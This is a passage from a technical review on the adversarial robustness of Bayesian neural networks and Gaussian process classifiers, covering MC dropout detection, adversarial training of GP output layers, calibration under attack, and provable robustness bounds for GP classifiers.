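where p is the vector of class probabilities from one pass and H is the entropy. If half the passes say "cat" with certainty and half say "dog", the mutual information is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If every pass gives each class 50%, it is zero, because the passes agree that the image is ambiguous. Smith and Gal reported that this measure could help to detect attacks on a ResNet-50 that distinguished cats from dogs.

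Feng and colleagues traced the result to errors in the code. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over a batch of images, was still in training mode. Because the code evaluated clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, the detector could have told the groups apart by their batch averages. The code also clipped the noisy control images to the wrong range, which made them nearly identical and gave them very low epistemic uncertainty. The double softmax appeared here too. After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over plain entropy.

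Ordinary PGD still met some shrinking gradients on this network. An attack designed to avoid them first targets the network with dropout switched off, which gives exact gradients, and then runs 40 steps against the uncertainty with dropout switched on. With a perturbation limit of 10/255, this attack lowered accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector. An attacker can therefore avoid much of the randomness by starting from the deterministic network that MC dropout is built on.

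Smith and Gal had also found a problem that arises without a clever attack. *Structure and Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Smith, 2022), a thesis that takes up this work, shows "garbage" images that a model classifies with high confidence. Smith concludes that Bayesian networks improve on deterministic ones near the data but extrapolate too confidently further away, because this tendency is built into standard architectures. This motivated the second half of the thesis, on deep kernel models such as DUE, whose output layer returns to its prior far from the data.

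### Replacing many samples with one network

In *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020) ran the closest test of what a BNN loses when a single pass replaces sampling. They drew posterior samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to training steps so that the weights move through the posterior. They then trained a single "student" network of the same architecture to copy the samples' predictions on training images with a little Gaussian noise added.

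On MNIST and CIFAR-10, FGSM and 40-step PGD succeeded much less often against the full set of posterior samples than against an ordinary network, and adding more samples lowered their success rate further. The distilled student was only slightly more robust than the ordinary network. Adding more noise during distillation helped a little but reduced accuracy on clean images. Vadera and colleagues conclude that the student fails to copy the posterior's predictions away from the training data, which is plausible because the student only saw inputs close to the training images.

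However, the two models did not face equally good attacks. Vadera and colleagues computed the gradient for the full set by averaging the gradients of the individual losses. They call this an incredibly strong attack because the attacker has access to every sample. The method needs only one network in memory at a time, but it is the weaker form of averaging. The student is an ordinary network, so its gradient was exact. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the quality of the attack, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the stronger form.

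The result also doesn't apply directly to a GP output layer, which computes a variance for each input. The student learned only class probabilities, and has no variance of its own and no mechanism that lowers its confidence as inputs move away from the training data. The result shows that copying a posterior's predictions near the data doesn't reproduce the posterior's behaviour elsewhere.

### Does randomness protect, or only add cost?

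Randomness can protect a prediction only if the prediction stays random. Suppose an attack on a two-class model lowers the correct class's probability to 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between passes. A single random pass would still be correct about a quarter of the time. The average of 100 passes has a standard deviation of 0.03, so it is almost always wrong. Averaging makes the uncertainty estimate reliable but removes the randomness that might have kept the prediction correct. A defender could use a single random pass, but clean predictions would then be noisier, and an attacker could try again.

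Sampling also increases the defender's computation by a larger factor than the attacker's. Feng and colleagues used 100 samples for each prediction but only ten for each attack step, where they found no need for more. A prediction therefore took 100 times as much computation as with a single network, and an attack step took ten times as much.

MC dropout ranked first in Ledda and colleagues' experiments, but they attacked the uncertainty, so the results don't show that randomness protects the predicted class. Comparisons between GP models and sampled networks depend on how the attack handles randomness. For example, the results of Jain and Anumasa's comparison of convolutional DGPs with Bayesian convolutional networks could depend on how many passes the attack averaged and whether it averaged predictions or gradients.

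## What happens when Gaussian process layers are trained adversarially?

Most of the BNNs and GP classifiers that failed under strong attacks had been trained only on clean images. Ordinary networks get most of their robustness from adversarial training, so the obvious next step is to train a GP layer the same way. The procedure needs few changes, but a GP's variance depends on where its training data lie, and adversarial training moves those data to the places an attacker would choose.

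### The objective and one training step

Take a network with a variational GP and inducing points as its output layer. Ordinary training maximises the ELBO,

Σₙ E[log p(yₙ | f(xₙ))] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)),

where f(xₙ) is the latent value for image n, and the average runs over the model's Gaussian for that value. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the distribution q(u) over the inducing outputs has strayed from the prior. Adversarial training takes each likelihood term at the worst perturbation within the allowed bound:

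J = Σₙ min over ‖δₙ‖ ≤ ε of E[log p(yₙ | f(xₙ + δₙ))] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)).

The KL term doesn't involve the inputs, so the attack can't change it. With every δₙ set to zero, J becomes the ordinary ELBO, so J can never exceed the ELBO and remains a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood of the clean data.

One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images, hold all parameters fixed, and start each δ at a random point within the bound.
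2. Pass x + δ through the network, compute the GP's mean and variance from the inducing-point formulas, and evaluate the expected log likelihood. Send the gradient back through the formulas and the network to the pixels, take a small step that lowers the likelihood, and project. Repeat this, typically ten times.
3. Evaluate J on the perturbed batch with the original labels.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed, differentiate J with respect to the network weights, the inducing locations, the mean and covariance of q(u), and the kernel's length scale and amplitude, and update them all.
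5. If the model uses spectral normalisation, rescale the weight matrices.

With a Gaussian likelihood, an example's loss is ((y − μ)² + s²)/2σ² plus a constant, so the attacker can raise it by increasing either the squared error or the predictive variance s². Suppose a GP with length scale 1 and amplitude 1 has one noise-free observation of 1 at x = 0, and the attacker may move that input by up to 1. At x = 1, the squared error is 0.15 and the variance is 0.63. About four fifths of the increase in loss comes from the variance, so the attacker is mostly searching for inputs on which the model is uncertain.

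The update in step 4 can reduce the loss in several ways that tend to lower the variance at the perturbed input. The network can move the perturbed image's features back towards those of its own class, the inducing points can move to where the perturbed features lie, and the covariance of q(u) can shrink there. The kernel's length scale can also grow. In the one-observation GP, doubling it lowers the variance at x = 1 from 0.63 to 0.22.

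### Perturbed inputs become familiar

The same GP shows why this is a problem. Adding a second noise-free training point at x = 1, as adversarial training would, reduces the variance there from 0.63 to 0, regardless of the point's label. The variance at x = 2, which still has no data, falls from 0.98 to 0.55. Noise reduces the effect only slightly. With a noise variance of 0.1, the variance at x = 1 falls from 0.67 to 0.09.

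Adversarial training can thus lower the GP's variance on perturbed inputs. This is derived from the GP formulas, not measured. If the model now gives the right class at x = 1, low variance there is desirable. But if a stronger attack still finds an error nearby, high variance will no longer flag it. An image from outside the training classes may also fall in the enlarged low-variance region.

Conflicting labels don't restore the variance either. Suppose the attack moves images of two classes to the same point, so that the GP has observations of +1 and −1 there, each with noise variance 0.1. The latent mean is 0, which makes the two classes equally likely, but the latent variance is only 0.05. A score based on the class probabilities would flag the input, but one based on the latent variance would not.

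A class label constrains the latent value less than a Gaussian observation does. Under the Laplace approximation that SNGP uses, a two-class example with predicted probability p adds only p(1 − p) to the precision, the inverse of the variance. If the variance at x = 1 is 0.63, one example there with p = 0.5 lowers it to 0.55, and forty lower it to 0.09. Forty examples with p = 0.99 lower it only to 0.51. Examples near the decision boundary therefore reduce the variance most, and adversarial training supplies many of them.

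The strength of the effect in a real network depends on the features. Perturbations of 8/255 per pixel cover very little of pixel space, and if training also stops them from moving the features far, the familiar region hardly grows. The derivation gives only the direction of the effect, so finding its size requires experiments.

### Adversarial training of DUE

The closest direct experiment is in a master's thesis, *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation* (Manunza, 2021). It trains DUE, the variational GP on spectrally normalised features, with two kinds of attack. One is PGD. The other, which the thesis calls an uncertainty targeted attack, takes the same steps but climbs the entropy H of the prediction instead of the loss:

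xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ H(xₜ))).

This entropy attack doesn't use the label, although the model update still uses the original one. In a model whose entropy peaks at the decision boundary, the attack moves an image up to the boundary and tends to stop there, whereas PGD continues into the other class. The thesis treats entropy as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but the entropy of an averaged prediction also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

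A toy dataset with two classes in a plane came closest to showing the familiarity effect visually. After clean training, DUE's entropy was high near the boundary and in regions without data. The entropy attack pushed some points towards the boundary and others into the empty regions. After training on these points, the model kept a sensible boundary but was less uncertain in the empty regions. Manunza suggests that the perturbed points had reduced the uncertainty there, as the derivation predicts. PGD training did much worse, leaving many clean points on the wrong side of the boundary and entropy high almost everywhere. However, the perturbation limit was large compared with the gap between the classes, so the task may have been close to impossible.

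The main experiment trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with three training runs per setting. The perturbation limit was 8/255 in training and testing, and the test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. Manunza repeated everything without spectral normalisation to see what it contributes.

| Training attack | With spectral normalisation | Without spectral normalisation |
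|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | slightly more robust than entropy training | higher peak in robust accuracy, then a decline |
| Entropy, 10 steps | higher clean accuracy, but sharp, brief drops in clean and robust accuracy | stable, and more robust than with normalisation |
| FGSM | robust accuracy oscillates | robust accuracy collapses around epoch 15 and doesn't recover |
| Entropy, 1 step | robust accuracy oscillates | a later, smaller drop, followed by recovery |

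Without normalisation, the PGD-trained models fell behind the entropy-trained ones at around epoch 60. With normalisation, neither of the two one-step methods was better than the other, because their robust accuracies kept crossing. Without it, the entropy version was clearly better. The collapse under FGSM is known as catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but loses its resistance to attacks with more steps.

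Manunza argues that spectral normalisation keeps the features well behaved under PGD training but prevents entropy training from exploring freely. The thesis also cites a proof by Roth and colleagues that PGD-based adversarial training is equivalent to a form of data-dependent operator norm regularisation. If so, adversarial training and spectral normalisation have partly the same effect, and an interaction between them is unsurprising. However, the late decline may just be overfitting. Ordinary networks trained with PGD also often lose robust accuracy late in training, and normalisation may have acted as a regulariser against this.

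The evidence has other limitations. The thesis is not peer-reviewed, and it plots the DUE results during training without stating accuracies. It includes no comparison with the same Wide ResNet trained with an ordinary softmax, so the effect of the GP layer can't be separated from that of the network. It also reports no tests with transferred adversarial examples or an attack on the features, which could have revealed gradient masking. The experiment shows that adversarial training of a GP output layer is feasible on CIFAR-10, but not that the GP makes the resulting classifier more robust.

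### The same training with MC dropout

Manunza does state accuracies for MC dropout. The network was a ResNet-18 with dropout after each layer, trained on CIFAR-10 with the same perturbation limit of 8/255. The PGD and entropy attacks in the test each used 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 94% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
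| FGSM | 84% | 91% | 0% | 2% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 82% | 54% | 49% | 76% |
| Entropy, 10 steps | 88% | 50% | 46% | 60% |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to nearly 50%, and the choice between PGD and entropy training mattered far less. Their confidence intervals overlap heavily for robust accuracy (49 ± 6% and 46 ± 6%) and also overlap for clean accuracy (82 ± 6% and 88 ± 4%), so the apparent advantage of entropy training on clean images is uncertain with three runs. The FGSM-trained network shows catastrophic overfitting, since it was more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images.

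Surprisingly, the last column shows that PGD training protected better against entropy attacks (76%) than training on entropy attacks did (60%). Manunza explains that the entropy attack stops near the boundary, so training on it amounts to PGD training with smaller perturbations. A test at the full limit is then harder than any attack used in training. This result is for MC dropout, but it matters for a GP layer because one might hope to secure the uncertainty by training directly on attacks that raise it.

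Entropy training looked best at very large perturbation limits. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Manunza trained networks with limits from 0.1 to 0.6 and found that clean accuracy fell quickly with PGD and slowly with entropy attacks. But at a limit of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so PGD training at such limits requires robustness that no classifier can achieve. An attack that stops at the decision boundary avoids this problem because training on it doesn't require full robustness.

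The thesis also applied both attacks to a network's internal features instead of its pixels. This matters for GP layers because attacking the features requires only the GP's formulas, not a pass through the network. When an ensemble of five networks was trained on perturbed MNIST features and then tested with PGD attacks on the images, entropy training gave higher clean accuracy and more robustness than PGD training. With MC dropout on top of a fixed feature extractor trained on clean images, PGD training became worse as the number of attack steps increased, but entropy training did not. Overall, training on feature attacks gave less robustness than training on image attacks. These tests did not include DUE.

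Pagliardini and colleagues developed the entropy attack further in *Improving Generalization via Uncertainty Driven Perturbations* (2022). They prove that training a linear model on such perturbations gives the maximum-margin decision boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training points. They also report a competitive trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy for nonlinear networks. The proof doesn't extend to a deep network with a GP layer, where entropy can also be high far from any boundary.

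### Uncertainty in adversarially trained Bayesian networks

Manunza first tested how adversarial training affects uncertainty, using a small variational BNN on MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.1. After clean training, ten-step PGD lowered the BNN's accuracy from about 98% to below 50%. After PGD training, robust accuracy came much closer to clean accuracy, and the BNN was clearly more uncertain about perturbed training images than about clean validation images. The same was true of MC dropout.

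The perturbed images therefore hadn't become fully familiar to the model, even though it had trained on such images throughout. The two sets of images also differed in whether they were in the training data, but a model is normally less uncertain about its training images, so the perturbation is the likely cause of the gap. However, these PGD examples were not designed to keep the uncertainty low.

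Training on perturbations that maximised epistemic uncertainty gave the BNN lower epistemic uncertainty on clean images than PGD training did. It also removed the initial delay seen with PGD, when accuracy stayed flat for almost 2,000 updates, possibly because the KL term dominated the bound at first.

Adv-BNN, by Xuanqing Liu and colleagues (2019), is the best-known BNN counterpart of the adversarial GP objective. It has the same structure as J, with a Gaussian distribution over all the network's weights in place of q(u). The paper reports 14% higher accuracy than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under PGD with perturbations limited to 0.035. Zimmermann's stronger attack later removed much of this gain.

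*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) gives this kind of training a firmer statistical basis. It treats the attacker as a random channel p(x′ | x, θ) that turns a clean input x into a corrupted input x′, and assumes during training that the label comes from the corrupted input. The likelihood of a label is then an average over attacks:

p(y | x, θ) = ∫ p(y | x′, θ) p(x′ | x, θ) dx′.

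Putting this likelihood into the ELBO gives a variational objective for a BNN. Standard adversarial training is the special case in which the channel always returns the worst perturbation and a single best estimate of the weights replaces the distribution over them.

J takes the first of these steps and keeps a distribution over the inducing outputs, but it uses a single perturbation chosen against the average over q(u), as a real attacker would have to. The channel can depend on θ, so each sampled network may face its own worst perturbation. Training against a separate worst case for every sample is more pessimistic, because the average of the separate minima can't exceed the minimum of the average.

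Under this framework, the variance after adversarial training is the uncertainty of a posterior under the altered likelihood, not of the posterior given the clean data. An earlier method, Bayesian Adversarial Learning (Ye and Zhu, 2018), alternated between sampling the weights and sampling perturbed data. The 2025 paper proves that these two sampling rules can't both come from one joint distribution, because the learner's rule favours a low loss on the perturbed data and the attacker's favours a high one. The algorithm may still work in practice, but the weights it samples don't come from a valid posterior.

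The experiments used a small convolutional BNN on MNIST with attacks of Euclidean length up to 2. PGD took 50 steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Clean NLL | PGD NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| The same, with Gaussian noise added to the attacks | 96% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
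| Mixture of several random attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Half clean, half attacks from a learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |

Adding noise to the attacks raised robust accuracy from 14% to 67%. However, the conventional baseline in the second row was trained only on one-step attacks, which often fails to give robustness against longer ones. The comparison therefore supports training on random attacks over training on one fixed, weak attack, but it doesn't show that random attacks beat ordinary ten-step PGD training.

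In another test, BNNs from the same framework had to classify the digits in a mix of digit and clothing images after discarding the half they were more uncertain about. This task is easy without an attacker. The attacker raised the entropy of the digits while trying to change their class, and lowered the entropy of the clothing images. The networks trained on mixed attacks and on the learned attacker did best at every attack strength. This suggests that, on this task, adversarial training can protect a BNN's uncertainty as well as its predictions.

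### A GP layer trained on neighbouring images

Javed, Mihaylova and Bouaynaya (2022), in *Robustness analysis of Gaussian process convolutional neural network with uncertainty quantification*, trained a GP layer for robustness without using attacks. Their CNN-GP has two convolutional layers and a GP classifier with inducing points. Training makes two updates per batch. One is the usual likelihood update. The other replaces the images with close neighbours and adds a loss that penalises the difference between the GP's predictions and the original labels. They tried several such losses, including the KL divergence.

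On MNIST, the KL version raised accuracy from 88% to 97% on clean images, 51% to 89% under Gaussian noise, and 65% to 72% under motion blur. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 67% to 73% on clean images, 10% to 26% under noise, and 11% to 38% under blur. These gains are large, but the baseline was poor. A small convolutional network normally exceeds 98% on MNIST, and Javed and colleagues' network reached 98.75% without the GP. The extra update for each batch may also account for part of the gain.

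The method isn't adversarial training, because it doesn't search for the neighbour that does the most damage. A neighbour may also belong to another class, in which case the model learns from a wrong label. In the one-observation GP, though, a neighbouring image, whatever its label, lowers the variance around it just as a perturbed image does.

The abstract of Javed and colleagues' paper mentions adversarial attacks, but the accuracy table covers only noise and blur. For FGSM, Javed and colleagues plot output variance against perturbation size on MNIST and propose using the early rise in variance as an alarm. They computed the FGSM gradient from the convolutional network's output rather than the GP's prediction, so the attack didn't fully target the model being tested.

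The CNN-GP was faster to test than MC dropout, taking 1.18 minutes compared with 7.27 minutes for 100 dropout passes, and its variance responded more reliably to noise. The dropout baseline reused the network that had been trained as the GP's feature extractor, which probably put it at a disadvantage. The CNN-GP's variance isn't deterministic either, since it comes from samples passed through a softmax. It is faster because it samples only the last layer.

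### Calibration after adversarial training

Adversarial training changes how confident a classifier is even without a GP. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) derives the change for two classes. Let z be the true probability of class A for an image, and suppose that an attacker can shift the predicted probability by β in either direction. Ordinary training with unlimited data leads to a prediction of z. Adversarial training minimises

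−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β),

where α is the prediction on the clean image. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1).

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the prediction is 0.74. Adversarial training has moved it towards 0.5 and raised the entropy from 0.33 to 0.57. This happens because the loss grows very steeply when a confident prediction is wrong, and the attacker makes such errors more likely.

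The paper concludes that adversarial training also protects the uncertainty estimates. To maximize the entropy, an attacker has to reach the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes difficult. The paper argues that an attacker who wants to lower the entropy has further to go, because the prediction starts with higher entropy. This second argument is weaker, since in the paper's example the attacker can still raise the probability from 0.74 to 0.94, above the true value of 0.9. The derivation also treats β as a constant, although training is supposed to reduce it.

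To test the claim, the 2024 paper introduces the uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce for an image within the perturbation limit. The experiments cover 23 adversarially trained networks, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, with limits of 8/255 and 4/255 and attacks of 150 steps. The paper reports that the results support its theory. None of the 23 networks has a GP layer, and uncertainty is measured by the entropy of a single softmax. The derivation assumes unlimited data, which removes epistemic uncertainty, so it doesn't apply to a GP's variance.

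The theorem and the familiarity effect together suggest that training a GP layer adversarially could move the two kinds of uncertainty in opposite directions. The entropy of the class probabilities would rise because the latent means move closer together, while the latent variance would fall around the perturbed inputs. A single score that combines the two, like SNGP's corrected probability, could hide both changes. This too is an inference from the formulas.

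Temperature scaling can correct underconfidence on clean images but worsen overconfidence under attack. In the example, multiplying the logit by 2.1 restores the clean prediction from 0.74 to 0.9 but also raises the attacked prediction from 0.94 to 0.997. A fair evaluation therefore has to report calibration on both clean and attacked images.

Real models don't always behave as the theorem predicts. In the 2025 experiments, the BNN trained on one-step attacks had a clean NLL of 2.82, worse than the 2.30 from uniform guessing, even though it classified 87% of the digits correctly. Underconfidence alone could not produce such a high NLL at that accuracy, so its errors must have been extremely confident. The better training methods kept the clean NLL between 0.22 and 0.38, still above the 0.12 of the network trained on clean images. Under PGD, every model in that comparison had a worse NLL than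 uniform guessing, including those that kept 60% to 70% accuracy.

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* describes a defence by Obadinma and colleagues that directly targets calibration. They trained networks on perturbations that make confidence as wrong as possible by raising it on errors and lowering it on correct predictions. They also proposed adjusting confidence scores after training.

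Neither the DUE nor the CNN-GP experiments report ECE or NLL after training for robustness. Manunza measured only the accuracy of the adversarially trained DUE models, on clean images and under PGD, and did not test whether they recognise unfamiliar images or keep a high variance under an adaptive attack. None of these studies trains SNGP or a composition of GPs adversarially. The 2024 paper attributes such gaps to Bayesian models being unpopular among researchers who work on adversarial training, which makes robust models with a principled measure of epistemic uncertainty hard to find.

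One could test the familiarity effect directly with mostly existing methods. This would involve training DUE on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD, recording the latent variance on clean, attacked and unfamiliar images, and then attacking both models while keeping the variance low. If adversarial training makes attacked inputs familiar, it should lower the variance on attacked images and at least some unfamiliar ones, even where robust accuracy improves.

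## What can be proved about the robustness of Gaussian process classifiers?

An attack test gives only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst perturbation. A robustness guarantee is a proof that a classifier makes the same decision for every input in a given region, so it also covers perturbations that no attack has found. The share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower limit on the same accuracy.

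GPs are good candidates for proofs because their mean and variance have exact formulas. Researchers have derived guarantees that hold around one test input and others that hold over the whole input domain. Both kinds apply to a single GP that takes the raw inputs.

### Bounding the prediction around one input

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for checking the robustness of a GP classifier at individual test inputs. The attacker may change each coordinate of the input by up to γ, so the possible inputs form a box T. The method looks for the lowest and highest class probability in T. If the clean input belongs to the positive class and the lowest probability of that class is above 0.5, T contains no adversarial example. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè,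 Blaas and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to more kernels, to regression and to sparse GPs.

Nobody has a general way to find this minimum exactly, so the method encloses it between two bounds:

1. **Mean.** The latent mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training point. As a function of squared distance, the RBF kernel is a convex curve, which lies above its tangents and below its chords. Replacing each kernel with the line that makes the sum smaller gives a quadratic function of the input. Its minimum over the box is easy to calculate, one coordinate at a time.
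2. **Variance.** An upper bound on the variance comes from a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. Finding the smallest variance is much harder, so the method settles for a lower bound, which requires 2N + 1 linear programs for N training points.
3. **Class probability.** With a probit link, the probability is Φ(μ/√(1 + s²)). Its lower bound uses the lowest possible mean. If that mean is positive, it also uses the highest possible variance, and otherwise the lowest.
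4. **Check.** The model's prediction at any input in T is an upper bound on the minimum.
5. **Split.** If the two bounds are too far apart, the method cuts the box in half along a random coordinate and repeats the calculation on the halves.

This procedure is called branch and bound. Patanè and colleagues prove that the bounds come within any chosen tolerance of each other after finitely many splits. The bounds are valid at every stage, so a user can stop early and still have a proof, though perhaps a weaker one.

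A small example shows why splitting T helps. A GP with length scale 1 and amplitude 1 has noise-free observations of +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2. The test input is −0.5, and the attacker may move it by up to 1.2, so T runs from −1.7 to 0.7. A crude lower bound on the mean uses the smallest kernel value over T for the positive observation and the largest for the negative one. This bound is −0.22, which doesn't rule out a change of class. It is loose because the smallest value occurs at −1.7 and the largest at 0.7, so no single input has both. After one split at −0.5, the bounds on the two halves are 0.22 and 0.41. Both are positive, which proves the class can't change.

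In a two-class problem, the sign of the latent mean decides the class, so the mean bound alone can determine whether an adversarial example exists. The variance bounds show how far the model's confidence can change. They also matter with more than two classes, where differences in variance can affect which class is predicted.

### Small regions, but better than a gradient attack

In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of coordinates that the attacker can change. Halving the range of every coordinate once produces 1,024 boxes for ten pixels and about 10⁵⁹ for a 14 × 14 image. With more than two classes, the computation also grows exponentially with the number of classes.

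The experiments were correspondingly small. Patanè and colleagues trained two-class GPs on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets: synthetic points in a plane, spam messages reduced to 11 features, handwritten 3s and 8s, and pictures of T-shirts and shirts. They shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels and used SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive patches, to select the few pixels that could change (ten in their examples). The guarantees therefore don't cover an FGSM or PGD attack that changes the whole image.

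Even so, the method found adversarial examples that an attack missed. Patanè and colleagues compared their bounds with Grosse and colleagues' FGSM-like attack on the latent mean, using one test input from each dataset. As γ grew, the bounds proved that adversarial examples existed for all four inputs. The attack found none for the synthetic point or the handwritten digit, and underestimated the worst case for the shirt. Near the synthetic point, the gradient pointed away from the decision boundary, so increasing γ didn't help. For the digits that Blaas and colleagues tested, the attack failed even when it could change the selected pixels over their full range. These results confirm that a gradient attack can fail on a GP that isn't robust, but four inputs are too few to show how often that happens.

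### Expectation propagation against the Laplace approximation

Patanè and colleagues also used their bounds to test whether the choice of approximate posterior affects robustness. They compared EP with the Laplace approximation, which SNGP uses. For 50 test inputs per dataset and γ = 0.1, they measured the gap δ between the highest and lowest class probability in the box. By this measure, EP made the model about five times more robust than Laplace did on the synthetic data and on 3s and 8s. The difference was smallest on spam.

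A fivefold smaller gap doesn't mean that an attacker needs a fivefold larger perturbation to change the predicted class. If the probability of a class can fall from 0.99 to 0.60, the gap is 0.39 but the prediction stays the same. If it can fall from 0.52 to 0.48, the gap is only 0.04 but the prediction can change. A model that gave every input a probability of 0.5 would have a gap of zero.

Blaas and colleagues suggest that EP is more robust than Laplace because its posterior is more accurate. On the synthetic data, EP's average distance from the HMC reference posterior was 0.14, compared with 1.04 for Laplace. The distances for EP and Laplace were 0.32 and 0.52 on the digits, and 0.32 and 0.35 on spam. EP improved robustness least on spam, where the two distances were closest, but three datasets are too few to establish a general relationship.

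Patanè and colleagues connect the result with the vanishing-gradient theorem for BNNs, but that theorem concerns gradients under an ideal posterior, while δ measures the effect of finite perturbations under an approximate posterior. They also found that δ fell as they spent more steps fitting the kernel settings.

Sparse GPs matter more for neural networks because several GP output layers use inducing points. Patanè and colleagues set γ = 0.15 and varied the number of training images from 250 to 7,500 and the number of inducing points from 100 to 500. More training images generally reduced the gap for two of the three sparse approximations they tried. The number of inducing points had little effect.

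### A guarantee for every possible input

*Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* derives a guarantee that holds from any starting point in the input domain, so it covers inputs that arrive later, which a bound around known test inputs doesn't. The guarantee concerns ℓ0 attacks, such as stickers on a road sign, in which the attacker may change a limited number of input features by any amount within their permitted range.

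The guarantee covers only confident errors. The paper calls a prediction confident if its latent mean lies below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the latent means on the training data. A successful attack must move the mean from one of these thresholds to the other, a distance t. The proof bounds the number of inputs the attacker must change to do so.

The RBF kernel makes this possible because it is a product of one factor per input, so changing one input affects only one factor in each term of the latent mean. The algorithm bounds the resulting change for each training point, which leaves a weighted sum of kernels in the remaining inputs. It must then find the highest value this sum can take.

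The algorithm projects the points onto a few principal components and evaluates the sum on a grid. The true peak may lie between grid points, so the algorithm divides the highest grid value by exp(−ds²/8l²), where s is the grid spacing, d the number of projected dimensions and l the length scale. It replaces the negative terms in a separate step, because the projection would be invalid for them. The result is a limit on how far changing one input can move the latent mean from any starting point in the domain. Adding up the largest of these limits until the total reaches t gives the minimum number of inputs an attacker must change.

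The limits can be very loose, because the worst positions for different training points may lie far apart along the same input. Dividing each input's range into slices tightens the limits. On a credit approval dataset with 14 inputs, t was 2.13. Without slicing, the limit for one input was 2.48, which is above t, so changing one input might have been enough. With 100 slices, the limit fell to 1.88, proving that an attacker must change at least two inputs. Slicing increased the calculation time from 49 to 335 seconds.

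For telling handwritten 0s from 1s using 475 pixels, the guarantees ranged from 15 to 76 pixels depending on the length scale, which was set by hand. The model with the 76-pixel guarantee had 100% test accuracy. The 2019 preprint of *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* also tested a zero-versus-one model with settings chosen by maximum likelihood, the ordinary way of fitting a GP, and could guarantee only three pixels. An attack on that model succeeded with five, so the bound was fairly tight, but the classifier was not very robust. On spam, the method could not rule out a successful attack that changed only one feature.

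### Why fewer inducing points can help

The bound adds up worst cases over all the kernels, so it becomes looser as the number of kernels grows. Replacing the training set with a few inducing points leaves fewer terms in the sum. The effect is clear in the credit data.

| Inducing points | Accuracy | Required change t | Limit for one input | Inputs an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2.28 | 1.62 | at least 2 |
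| 4 | 80% | 2.13 | 1.88 | at least 2 |
| 6 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.64 | at least 1 |
| 8 | 82% | 1.44 | 23.22 | at least 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.33 | 70.77 | at least 1 |

A search over five million pairs of inputs found that the loss of protection was real, not just a weakness of the proof. With six or more inducing points, changing one input was enough, whereas with two, the search found no successful change to fewer than three inputs. A likely reason is that closely spaced inducing points allow a steeper latent mean.

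But sparsity doesn't always help. When the task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the guarantee reached two pixels only with 128 inducing points, the largest number tested. Patanè and colleagues found a small effect, but they used at least 100 inducing points and measured a different kind of robustness, so the results don't conflict.

The whole-domain guarantee is also limited to two classes. It ignores the GP's variance, which is safe with two classes but makes the bound looser. It doesn't rule out a change from 55% confidence in one class to 55% in the other. It also doesn't protect against attacks that change every pixel slightly, as FGSM and PGD do, because it covers only attacks that change a limited number of pixels.

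### Why the proofs don't reach a GP on deep features

Applying the method of Patanè and colleagues to a GP output layer would first require a region of feature space that contains the features of every altered image. The proof is useful only if that region is small enough to exclude other classes.

Spectral normalisation provides such a region through the two-sided Lipschitz condition, but the region is far too large. If the inner function of each residual block has Lipschitz constant 0.9, one block can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.9, and ten blocks by up to 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. An input change of Euclidean length 0.1 could therefore move the features by up to 61.

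If the GP has length scale 1 and an image's features lie three units from the decision boundary, this bound guarantees that the predicted class won't change only for perturbations shorter than 3/613, or about 0.005. Changing a single pixel value by two brightness levels out of 256 exceeds that limit. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation about 350 times as long as the limit.

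A constant of 0.9 is acceptable for distance awareness, but a useful robustness bound requires a much smaller one. With a constant of 0.1, ten blocks stretch distances by a factor of at most 2.6, but each block changes its input very little, and the 8/255 perturbation could still move the features by as much as 4.5. The bounds for real image models are even looser. With the cap of 6 that Liu and colleagues used for SNGP, a block with a single weight matrix could stretch distances sevenfold.

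These figures are worst cases. Verification methods for ordinary networks, such as constraint solving and convex relaxation, make tighter bounds possible for individual images. One could use such a method to enclose the features in a box and then apply branch and bound to the GP. However, the GP layer in SNGP's image experiments received 128 features, and halving the box once along each feature would produce about 3 × 10³⁸ smaller boxes.

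The ℓ0 guarantee applies to features, and changing one pixel can change every feature. A proof that an attacker must alter at least 20 features therefore doesn't imply that the attacker must alter more than one pixel.

### Extending the proofs to DGPs

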